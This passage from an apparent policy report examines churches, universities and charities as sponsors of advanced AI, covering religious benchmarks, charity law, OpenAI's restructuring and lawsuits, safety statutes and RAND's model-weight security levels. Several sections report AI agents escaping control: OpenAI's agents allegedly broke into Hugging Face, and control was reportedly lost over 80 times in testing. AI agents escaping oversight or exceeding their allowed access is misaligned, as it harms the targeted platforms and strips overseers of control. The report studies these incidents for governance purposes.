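CEFE-AI (2026) denies that it is a proselytising effort or an arbiter of "a single truth", and its four universities come from different traditions, which makes it harder for one creed to take over. But the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns Brigham Young University, which leads the project. Gerrit Gong, one of the church's apostles, announced the consortium's formation, according to BYU Magazine's *Gerrit W. Gong Announces AI Group to Address Religious Bias*. None of the four partners is Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist.

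Other evaluators reward different things. Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, wrote more than 1,200 questions and had an AI model grade the answers. When it narrowed the questions to a Christian perspective, the average score on faith was 48 out of 100. Gloo complained that models called God a "higher power" and prayer "mindfulness", wording that some other users might prefer. The evangelical organisation Évangile21 tested 46 models on theology, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) found that ethics scores changed significantly when a question included "according to Christianity". Graham and Noble also consider it unhelpful that models often list many religious views.

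The finding about wording suggests that models can often explain Christian teaching but do not offer it unprompted. This reflects a choice about whether it is polite to raise religion unasked as much as a lack of knowledge, and believers disagree about the right choice. A church can still publish its questions and marking rules for others to dispute, but it could not be nearly as open about a powerful model of its own.

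Sanders has suggested that the Vatican create an authoritative Catholic benchmark. He has a commercial interest in this, because his company, Longbeard, hopes to sell the most faithful model. The Vatican would need to ensure that Longbeard neither writes nor marks the test.

### Why outsiders might trust a church

Churches can plan over longer periods than most AI companies have existed. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and a presence in nearly every country, so it could not exclude foreigners as completely as a national AI project might. Its admirers also see this reach as a moral advantage. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* describes a symposium where a speaker named Ahmari praised the encyclical for expressing an "older universalism". Churches have also sometimes opposed powerful governments when a company with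 contracts to protect would have kept quiet.

These advantages are real but easy to overstate. Catholics do not elect the pope or most bishops, so a worldwide membership does not give the hierarchy even its own members' consent to build advanced AI. A church may have no software to sell, but it usually wants converts. Sanders thinks AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". The non-distribution constraint does not limit this reward, just as it does not limit the prestige of being first. A church that believed its model was saving souls might be more reluctant to switch it off than a company would be to drop an unprofitable product.

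### Money, secrecy and abuse

In February 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with the Latter-day Saint church and Ensign Peak Advisors, which manages its investments. From 1997 to 2019 Ensign Peak did not file the public reports that large investors must make. It instead created 13 shell companies, with the church's knowledge and approval, and filed reports in their names to hide the size of the portfolio, which held about $32 billion in shares by 2018. Ensign Peak paid a $4 million penalty and the church paid $1 million. The church said it had relied on legal advice and regretted its mistakes.

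The SEC did not accuse anyone of stealing, and Ensign Peak has since reported in its own name. But church leaders hid the fund because they feared how people would react to its size. A sponsor of advanced AI would often have a similar motive to hide information, such as a test result showing that its model could help someone make a weapon.

The Vatican's Secretariat of State put about €350 million into a London property and lost well over €100 million. After an investigation, a Vatican court sentenced Cardinal Angelo Becciu in December 2023 to five and a half years in prison for embezzlement. He denies wrongdoing and appealed. Putting a cardinal on trial showed some willingness to enforce the rules against powerful people. However, during the investigation Pope Francis had secretly signed four decrees that gave prosecutors wider powers. He could change the rules of a case while it was under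 way because the pope is the Vatican's ruler, supreme lawmaker and supreme judge. If a pope promised to limit an AI project, outsiders would worry that he might change those rules too.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to trace the finances of a laboratory that was legally part of a church. Most American charities must publish an annual return that shows their income, spending and leaders' pay, but churches need not file one. OpenAI's critics could read its tax returns to check how it described its mission over the years, but they would have no such returns for a church's laboratory.

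The Catholic Church's handling of child abuse by priests is the gravest evidence against it, and the most relevant, because it shows how the institution responded to warnings. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, argues that secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy made honest self-examination nearly impossible. A 1985 report described the problem as widespread. Eight years later, in his first formal communication on the crisis, John Paul II treated abuse mainly as sin and spent a paragraph condemning media sensationalism. The American bishops adopted serious reforms only after the Boston Globe's investigation in 2002.

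Hurley nevertheless thinks this experience qualifies the Church to advise on governing AI, provided it keeps reforming itself. He notes that Leo even thanks journalists for their help, and he believes churches and AI companies both need outsiders to correct them. This is a persuasive case for having the Church advise on AI but not for having it build AI, since its reforms came decades late and under pressure from a newspaper. An AI laboratory that ignored its engineers' warnings for even a few months could do irreversible harm.

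This evidence comes mainly from two large hierarchical churches. A Quaker meeting or an independent Baptist congregation governs itself very differently, but would have far less money for computing.

### What a church would have to change

The record best supports churches as judges of other people's models, because religious universities have already done this publicly and others can check their work. It gives some support to churches as advisers, although nobody has yet shown that their advice changed a model. Their role as funders is largely untested, and the case for churches building models themselves is weak.

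A church that wanted to sponsor advanced AI could start by putting the laboratory in a separate charity that publishes its accounts and safety test results. People from outside the faith would need enough seats on the board to stop a release, and the clergy could not be allowed to dismiss them for doing so. Engineers would need a way to report concerns to someone outside the church. The laboratory would also have to label its religious teaching clearly, let users opt out of it, and submit its models to tests written by another body.

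These changes would be hardest for the Catholic Church. Under canon law, the pope has supreme power and nobody may judge him, so one pope's promise of independence would not bind the next. The Church would have to place the laboratory under the civil law of another country, whose courts could enforce the promise against the Vatican.

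## Laws and court cases that hold a non-commercial developer to account

A court can enforce a sponsor's promises only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. Shareholders can sue a company's directors for breaking its rules, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help usually cannot sue it. Judges have long worried that if all its beneficiaries could sue, a charity would spend its donations on lawyers.

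### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

In the United States, enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who are elected in most states. Two of them oversee OpenAI because it is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI notes that the state's authority extends to charities from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people, and her office represents the beneficiaries of non-profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

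California law also lets a few insiders sue over the assets of a charity incorporated there. They include directors, officers and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a director who sues and then loses their board seat may continue the case. If OpenAI had been a California charity, the directors who left in November 2023 could have sued before they resigned and continued the case afterwards, if they could pay for it.

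Other people have to persuade an attorney general to act, and the attorney general is free to refuse. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a coalition asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI and sue.

The public would still have no right to sue if the charity became a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or at least $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit.

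In England, a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's bank account and suspend or remove its trustees without first winning a lawsuit. But the Commission does not directly supervise some universities, including Oxford and University College London, which lead the two new UKRI laboratories. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, oversees them as charities instead.

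In Switzerland, a public authority supervises foundations and checks that they spend their assets on their purpose. Since 2024, founders, later contributors, beneficiaries and past or present board members have been able to complain to that authority if they have a legitimate interest. Under such a rule, Elon Musk and the directors who dismissed Sam Altman could probably have complained about OpenAI without suing. Church foundations are generally exempt from this supervision.

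### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, each in return for a list of conditions. Not For Private Gain compared the two lists and found them nearly the same, though only California requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state. None of the conditions carries its own penalty, so the last column of the table is an inference from the memorandum and general charity law.

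| Condition | What OpenAI agreed to | What the state could do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Ask a court to restore the Foundation's power |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation, has a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions, and can halt a release | Ask a court to enforce the right, though nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded |
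| Priority of mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Sue, and then prove what the directors had in mind |
| Independent directors | Within a year, two directors sit only on the Foundation's board, and most of the company's directors are independent | Ask a court to order an appointment |
| Notice of changes | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a cut in its own rights | Sue before the change takes effect, but not veto it |
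| Reporting | The company publishes a progress report every year, and its senior staff are available to meet the state every quarter | Ask a court to order publication |

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, also kept all his other legal rights, so he could still use charity law to seek the return of misused assets or the removal of directors. Delaware's announcement does not specify a remedy, but Attorney General Jennings has similar powers under Delaware law.

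Bonta's strongest threat is probably to reopen the restructuring. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If it had not, he could argue that the agreement no longer bound him. This would be much harder once thousands of ordinary investors owned shares, which may be why a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project urged him to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI's public share sale.

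Several conditions are weaker than they look. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds its special shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board. The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. OpenAI also promised to leave the charity's mission unchanged "as of the Recapitalization", so the promise may not cover later years.

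The rule on notice is stronger. The 21-day period starts only once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review them. That funding partly addresses Aprill and her co-authors' worry that regulators would lack the money to intervene, but it covers only reviews of these particular changes.

Bonta also has reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The memorandum's first condition keeps both headquarters in California, and its opening clauses describe the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state. Enforcing the safety conditions harshly might put some of those jobs and revenue at risk. A regulator would face less of this conflict with a charity that had no large company attached, but would also have less reason to pay attention to it.

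Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's non-profit was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Zico Kolter's testimony about two delayed releases has since weakened that claim. The conditions on directors have also had some effect. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, but not the company's, a few weeks before the one-year deadline. California's text calls for a "current" director, which he was not when OpenAI signed, but a lawsuit over that word would be petty.

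### Musk's attempt to enforce a founding promise

As a donor, Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's purpose. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) listed 21 claims, including breach of charitable trust, false advertising and racketeering. A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Musk said he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit.

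The case depended almost entirely on whether those conditions had created a trust. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's company from leaving the non-profit's control. If they had not, Musk would have no right to sue. In March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring before a trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

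In January 2026 the judge let the case go to a jury. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because his $38 million had reached it through an intermediary, but she rejected that argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The ruling helps donors who give through a fund or a foundation, though it settled only that the use of an intermediary did not defeat Musk's claim.

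By the end of the trial, the main remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give OpenAI's non-profit up to $134 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

The jury never ruled on any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he had missed the deadline because he had stopped giving in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. On May 18, 2026, all nine jurors sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory,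 but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

No court has decided whether OpenAI's early promises created a charitable trust, whether its leaders breached it, or whether a donor could enforce it. The usual legal view is that enforcing such a trust is the state's job, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join Musk's case.

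Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling about donors.

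The time limit makes mission drift hard to stop, because a donor has a weak case after the first small departure and may have run out of time once the change is obvious. California's attorney general has ten years to bring most claims over charitable assets, which suits gradual change much better.

Donors can protect themselves better by putting their conditions in a contract. For example, a donor could give a university $40 million for an AI laboratory under a contract that requires it to publish every model's weights and to repay the money if it stops. A court could enforce that contract without deciding whether a trust existed. But the contract would only weakly restrain a successful developer, because such a developer could repay the money and continue. OpenAI could have repaid Musk's $38 million many times over and carried on as it did.

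### The state actions of November 2026

The attorneys general began scrutinizing OpenAI again after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta opened an investigation in September and sent a subpoena at the end of that month, as Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The subpoenas require OpenAI to hand over information but are not accusations that it broke the law.

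California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation.

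No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

A year earlier, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General had said that his agreement ensured that "safety will be prioritized". He now alleges that OpenAI put growth first. But he is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims he could bring against almost any business, and not for breach of charitable trust or of the memorandum. If he wins, the judgment may therefore show little about whether the 2025 conditions can bind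 a charity.

He may have had good practical reasons for this choice. He only has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did to prove a misleading statement, whereas enforcing the condition that the mission take priority would require him to show that directors had weighed investors' interests in a safety decision. California's AI safety law, SB 53, might also have been harder to use, because most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

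States can also use general law against a charity based elsewhere. The Florida Attorney General named the Foundation in a consumer-protection suit in June 2026, although neither the Foundation nor the company is headquartered in Florida.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000, too little to affect OpenAI much. If it counted a million misled users separately, they would owe up to $5 billion. The Foundation would pay its half from money meant for charity, leaving less for the medical research and other causes it supports. A court order to change how the company tests its models would avoid this problem.

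### Which AI safety laws reach a sponsor with little revenue

AI safety laws regulate developers whether or not they are charities, but the American ones depend heavily on size. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

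Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. A smaller frontier developer has lighter duties. It must publish a short report when it releases a model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also may not stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers. But only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A small charity that trained a frontier model and hid a critical safety incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

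Even a large developer partly controls what the law requires of it, because it writes the framework that the state enforces. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for publishing a second framework in May 2026, written for SB 53 and the European rules, that is narrower than its voluntary one. The new framework mostly covers models released to outsiders, and drops a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability. A university could write an equally narrow framework.

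New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers above it must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, had no revenue threshold. It covered anyone who had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, but exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research. Lawmakers later rewrote much of the bill, so a university would need to check the final text before relying on that exemption.

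Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit would be especially useful for a sponsor such as a private foundation, which few outsiders have the power to examine, but sponsors below the law's size threshold would be exempt.

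The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not from these duties. The Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, or to research on any model before its release.

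None of the university and non-profit models described earlier comes near the American thresholds. Developers often estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 63% of the European threshold and 6% of the Californian one.

### A university model with no sales

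Suppose a private American university trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download the weights for free. A donor pays for the final training run, which costs about $280 million if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The university earns nothing from the model, but has an annual income of $3 billion from tuition, research grants and a hospital.

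| Law | Does it reach the university? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, and probably with the full duties | Whether "gross revenues" include income that has nothing to do with AI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Uncertain | Whether the university exemption survived, and whether a public release counts as academic research |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, if it measures size as California does | The same question about revenue |
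| EU AI Act | Probably | Whether a free release counts as commercial activity |

This university would probably be a large frontier developer under SB 53 even if it had never sold an AI product. The law's revenue test covers a developer's gross revenues, not just its revenue from AI. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", but tuition and hospital fees are revenue in the ordinary sense. A rich foundation may also meet the test, though a court would have to decide whether investment income counts.

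Moving the laboratory into a separate company would not avoid SB 53's revenue threshold, because the law also counts the revenue of any organisation that controls the developer. A consortium might stay below the threshold, though. Twelve universities with combined revenue of tens of billions could set up an independent body that none of them controlled, and only that body's own revenue, say $400 million a year in grants, would count. It could train the same model with only the lighter duties, and would face no fines under SB 53 for neglecting them.

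In Europe the university's income would affect only the size of a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The model has used twenty times the threshold amount of compute. A general-purpose model that anyone can download for any purpose is hard to describe as solely for scientific research. The university's best argument would be that it had not put the model on the market, because the Act applies that phrase to supply "in the course of a commercial activity". But supply can be commercial even when it is free, and under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, non-profits can also act commercially, depending on how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. A single release for other researchers might fall outside the Act, but a public chatbot with regular updates almost certainly would not.

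If the university never released the model, the European rules on general-purpose models would probably not apply. California would still require summaries of the risks from internal use, but only if the university counted as a large developer. These gaps matter because a model can do harm before its release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment.

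## What security assessments and incidents show

A sponsor can also lose control of a model before release if someone steals it and removes any limits the sponsor built in. To help developers judge their defences, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels for model weights.

### The five levels and their attackers

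Each level matches a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the approximate maximum resources each class could commit to a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What they can spend on one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step logins, regular software updates |
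| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one insider | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, checks on insiders, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware that limits outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
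| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | No network connection to the outside, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. SL3 is harder because it has to stop the sponsor's own staff, who already have passes and passwords. At SL4 developers can no longer trust ordinary software and hardware at critical points, and may have to redesign their data centres.

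Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps protect frontier models because their weights are so large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the sponsor time to notice. A model the size of Apertus, at about 140 gigabytes, would take only 39 hours. A university's smaller model is therefore easier to steal, although it is also less valuable to a thief.

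RAND's experts agreed on the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND's scale is probably a better guide to which attackers a sponsor should worry about than to whether its defences would hold.

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work could take years and that SL5 was "currently not possible", but it did not estimate how many years each level would take. In Dean's anonymous poll for *Security Forecast* (2025), security professionals broadly agreed that a company would need government help and more than six months to reach SL5.

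According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a developer could now use proven technology to build an SL5 centre for running finished models. The centre would have fixed software and very few outside connections, so it might suit an emergency service but would be of little use to a laboratory still training its model.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

In December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Another summary of the same story puts both companies below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The difference matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, but outsiders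 can't tell which summary is correct without seeing the reviews.

Either rating would probably be an improvement on 2024, when Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Two of the richest AI developers have apparently needed two years to get close to SL3, and neither could reliably keep out a capable state.

Simple mistakes can also undo expensive defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that rates the leading companies at roughly SL3, lists three lapses at Anthropic that spring. None seems to have required an intelligence agency's skills. A misconfigured publishing system revealed details of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic then accidentally exposed a product's source code, and an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

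Attacks are also getting cheaper. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, thinks AI models that can break into a whole business network without a skilled human could spread within a year (RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026)). If they do, an amateur with $1,000 might have the abilities of a criminal gang, and a sponsor would need a higher level to stay as safe as it is now.

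### A university, a church and a charity

Universities are hard to secure because they have open campuses, departments that buy their own computers, and visiting researchers who come and go every term. In late 2018 hackers broke into the Australian National University and stole staff and student records, which the university did not discover until about six months later. It estimated that the hackers were a team of 5 to 15 people, about the size of group that SL3 is meant to stop.

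Many universities could probably run one locked building at SL3. Staff there could not use their own laptops for AI research or plug in memory sticks, and software would monitor for unusual behaviour. Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights because people carry them in their heads. To keep ideas safe from intelligence agencies, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest reviewing staff's publications and social media posts, restricting foreign travel and making staff report relationships. Against the most capable states, they also suggest housing staff on site, and few professors would accept all these terms.

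A university could protect its weights much more strictly than its ideas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow. Only a few engineers would have access to the weights, while everyone else kept publishing. But published methods also help rivals. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

A church's staff may be very loyal and still leak information. In 2012 a Vatican court convicted Pope Benedict XVI's butler, Paolo Gabriele, of stealing papal documents, which he had passed to a journalist because he believed he was helping the Church. A worldwide church also has clergy and members in countries whose governments could threaten them or their families. An AI laboratory would make a church a far more valuable target for hackers than it is now. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future reported that hackers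 it linked to the Chinese state had targeted the Vatican's network shortly before talks about the appointment of bishops.

A charity can choose its staff and premises more freely, but it may struggle to pay for security. RAND expects qualified security staff to be available at all times from SL2 upwards, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year, which is a lot for a laboratory on LawZero's budget. An intelligence agency could assign 100 people to a single routine operation, half as many as Ai2's total staff at the start of 2026.

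Volunteers make vetting harder still, because a project may never meet them. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that a contributor known as Jia Tan had hidden malicious code in XZ Utils, a free program that many Linux systems use. Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. An AI charity could still let volunteers write tests or clean data, but it would have to check their code and deny them access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts would limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which would exclude nearly all of the roughly 1,000 people who worked on BLOOM.

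Most of these sponsors would also rent their computers. At SL1 and SL2 renting helps, because a large cloud provider guards its buildings better than a small charity could. At SL4 renting becomes a problem, because the sponsor needs changes to hardware it does not own. The sponsor would also struggle to compare providers' security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, reports that there is no security standard specifically for AI data centres and that those under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

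Confidential computing could help tenants by keeping data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so the machine's owner cannot read the weights. RAND's experts strongly favoured it but thought in 2024 that it was not yet ready for everyday use.

### What needs a state's help

A sponsor can buy most of what it needs for security up to SL3. Above that level, governments control some of the people, information and legal powers it needs.

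| Need | What a sponsor can buy | What it needs from a state |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy staff | Reference checks, training, a team that looks for insider threats | Security clearances, and legal permission for intrusive vetting |
| Secure buildings | Guards, locked rooms, a separate site | Help to build an SL5 centre that can train models |
| Realistic tests | Professional hackers who look for weaknesses | Tests that use intelligence agencies' own methods |
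| Warning of attacks | Commercial reports on known hackers | Secret intelligence about what other states are planning |

Employment law limits how even a rich sponsor can vet its staff. An American employer generally may not reject a refugee or permanent resident for lacking citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it, and most private employers may not give lie-detector tests. Churches may prefer members of their own faith when hiring, but shared faith is a poor substitute for vetting. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that AI developers may need exemptions from employment law and cites the rules for nuclear sites as a precedent.

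Nevo expects SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. A foundation with a $50 billion endowment could spend most of it on one centre and still need the government's permission to use it.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private businesses. Their reasoning applies at least as strongly to charities, since the theft of a model would harm the public whoever owned it. A government that took on this responsibility would also want a say in whom a charity hired and what it published.

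### Universities and non-profits with secrets to keep

Universities have worked under military security before. The University of California began running Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in 1943. The university employed the scientists, but the Army guarded the site, censored the mail and restricted travel. Most of the university's regents did not know what the laboratory was making. Even so, at least three people there passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the machinist David Greenglass.

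The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for six decades, and security incidents embarrassed it in the last years. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, with mishandling nuclear weapons data that he had copied onto portable tapes. They never proved that he was a spy. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for his nine months in solitary confinement. In 2000 two hard drives of weapons data disappeared and then turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the director halted most work because two classified disks seemed to be missing, but investigators concluded that the disks had never existed.

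By then the Energy Department had decided to open the contract to competition for the first time, after scandals over purchasing and lost property. A partnership between the university and three companies, led by the engineering firm Bechtel, won the contract and took over in June 2006. Bringing in companies did not solve the security problem, as police on a drugs case found classified documents from the laboratory at a worker's home that October. Since 2018 Los Alamos has been run by a partnership that includes no companies, made up of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the non-profit research organisation Battelle.

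This record shows that a university can manage secret work for a very long time, with some serious failures, but it does not show that a university could sponsor such work. The sponsor of Los Alamos was the federal government, which paid for it, decided what it would make and could replace the university as its contractor.

The American government also relies on federally funded research and development centres. Universities, companies and non-profits such as MITRE, the Aerospace Corporation and RAND run them under long contracts. An agency must review whether a centre is still needed before renewing its contract. The centres can see secrets that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose their affairs to the agency and generally stay out of competition with private companies.

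In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, began secretly copying the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and newspapers published them in 1971. By the standards of SL3, RAND failed to stop an insider. But the papers also showed that the government had misled the public about the war. An AI laboratory that could prevent every leak could also hide its own misconduct.

Secret work also conflicts with campus life. After protests during the Vietnam War, MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems and became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also does secret military research and is miles from the main campus. A university that wanted SL4 protection for an AI model would probably have to separate the work from its campus in a similar way, and the students and professors who were meant to keep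 the project honest could no longer walk in and see it.

### Publishing the weights or guarding them

Many sponsors would rather avoid this secrecy by publishing their weights, as most of the university projects do. Open weights address one worry about hidden power very well, because anyone could keep a copy of the model and compare it with the new version. A church or foundation therefore could not secretly change a model people relied on, or cut off users it disliked. Researchers could also study the model without the sponsor's permission.

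However, publishing one model does not prove that the sponsor isn't keeping a stronger one private. It also makes the model permanently available to every attacker on RAND's scale, including an amateur with $1,000. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and researchers consider such models easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

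The strongest objection to guarding a model's weights is that it may only delay others from getting similar abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). In 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. But AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. Even a five-month delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the new models can find.

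Whether to publish a model therefore depends on how much it would add to existing dangers. A small model for reading manuscripts would add almost nothing, but the first model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon could add a great deal, however good the sponsor's intentions. For models between these extremes, a sponsor could give outsiders access gradually.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | What the sponsor can take back |
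|---|---|---|
| Access through a website or programming interface | How the model behaves | All future access |
| Supervised study on the sponsor's own computers | Its behaviour and inner workings | All future access, unless someone copies the weights |
| Weights lent to approved researchers | The whole finished model | Nothing, once one copy leaks |
| Weights published after a delay | The whole finished model, but later | Nothing after publication |

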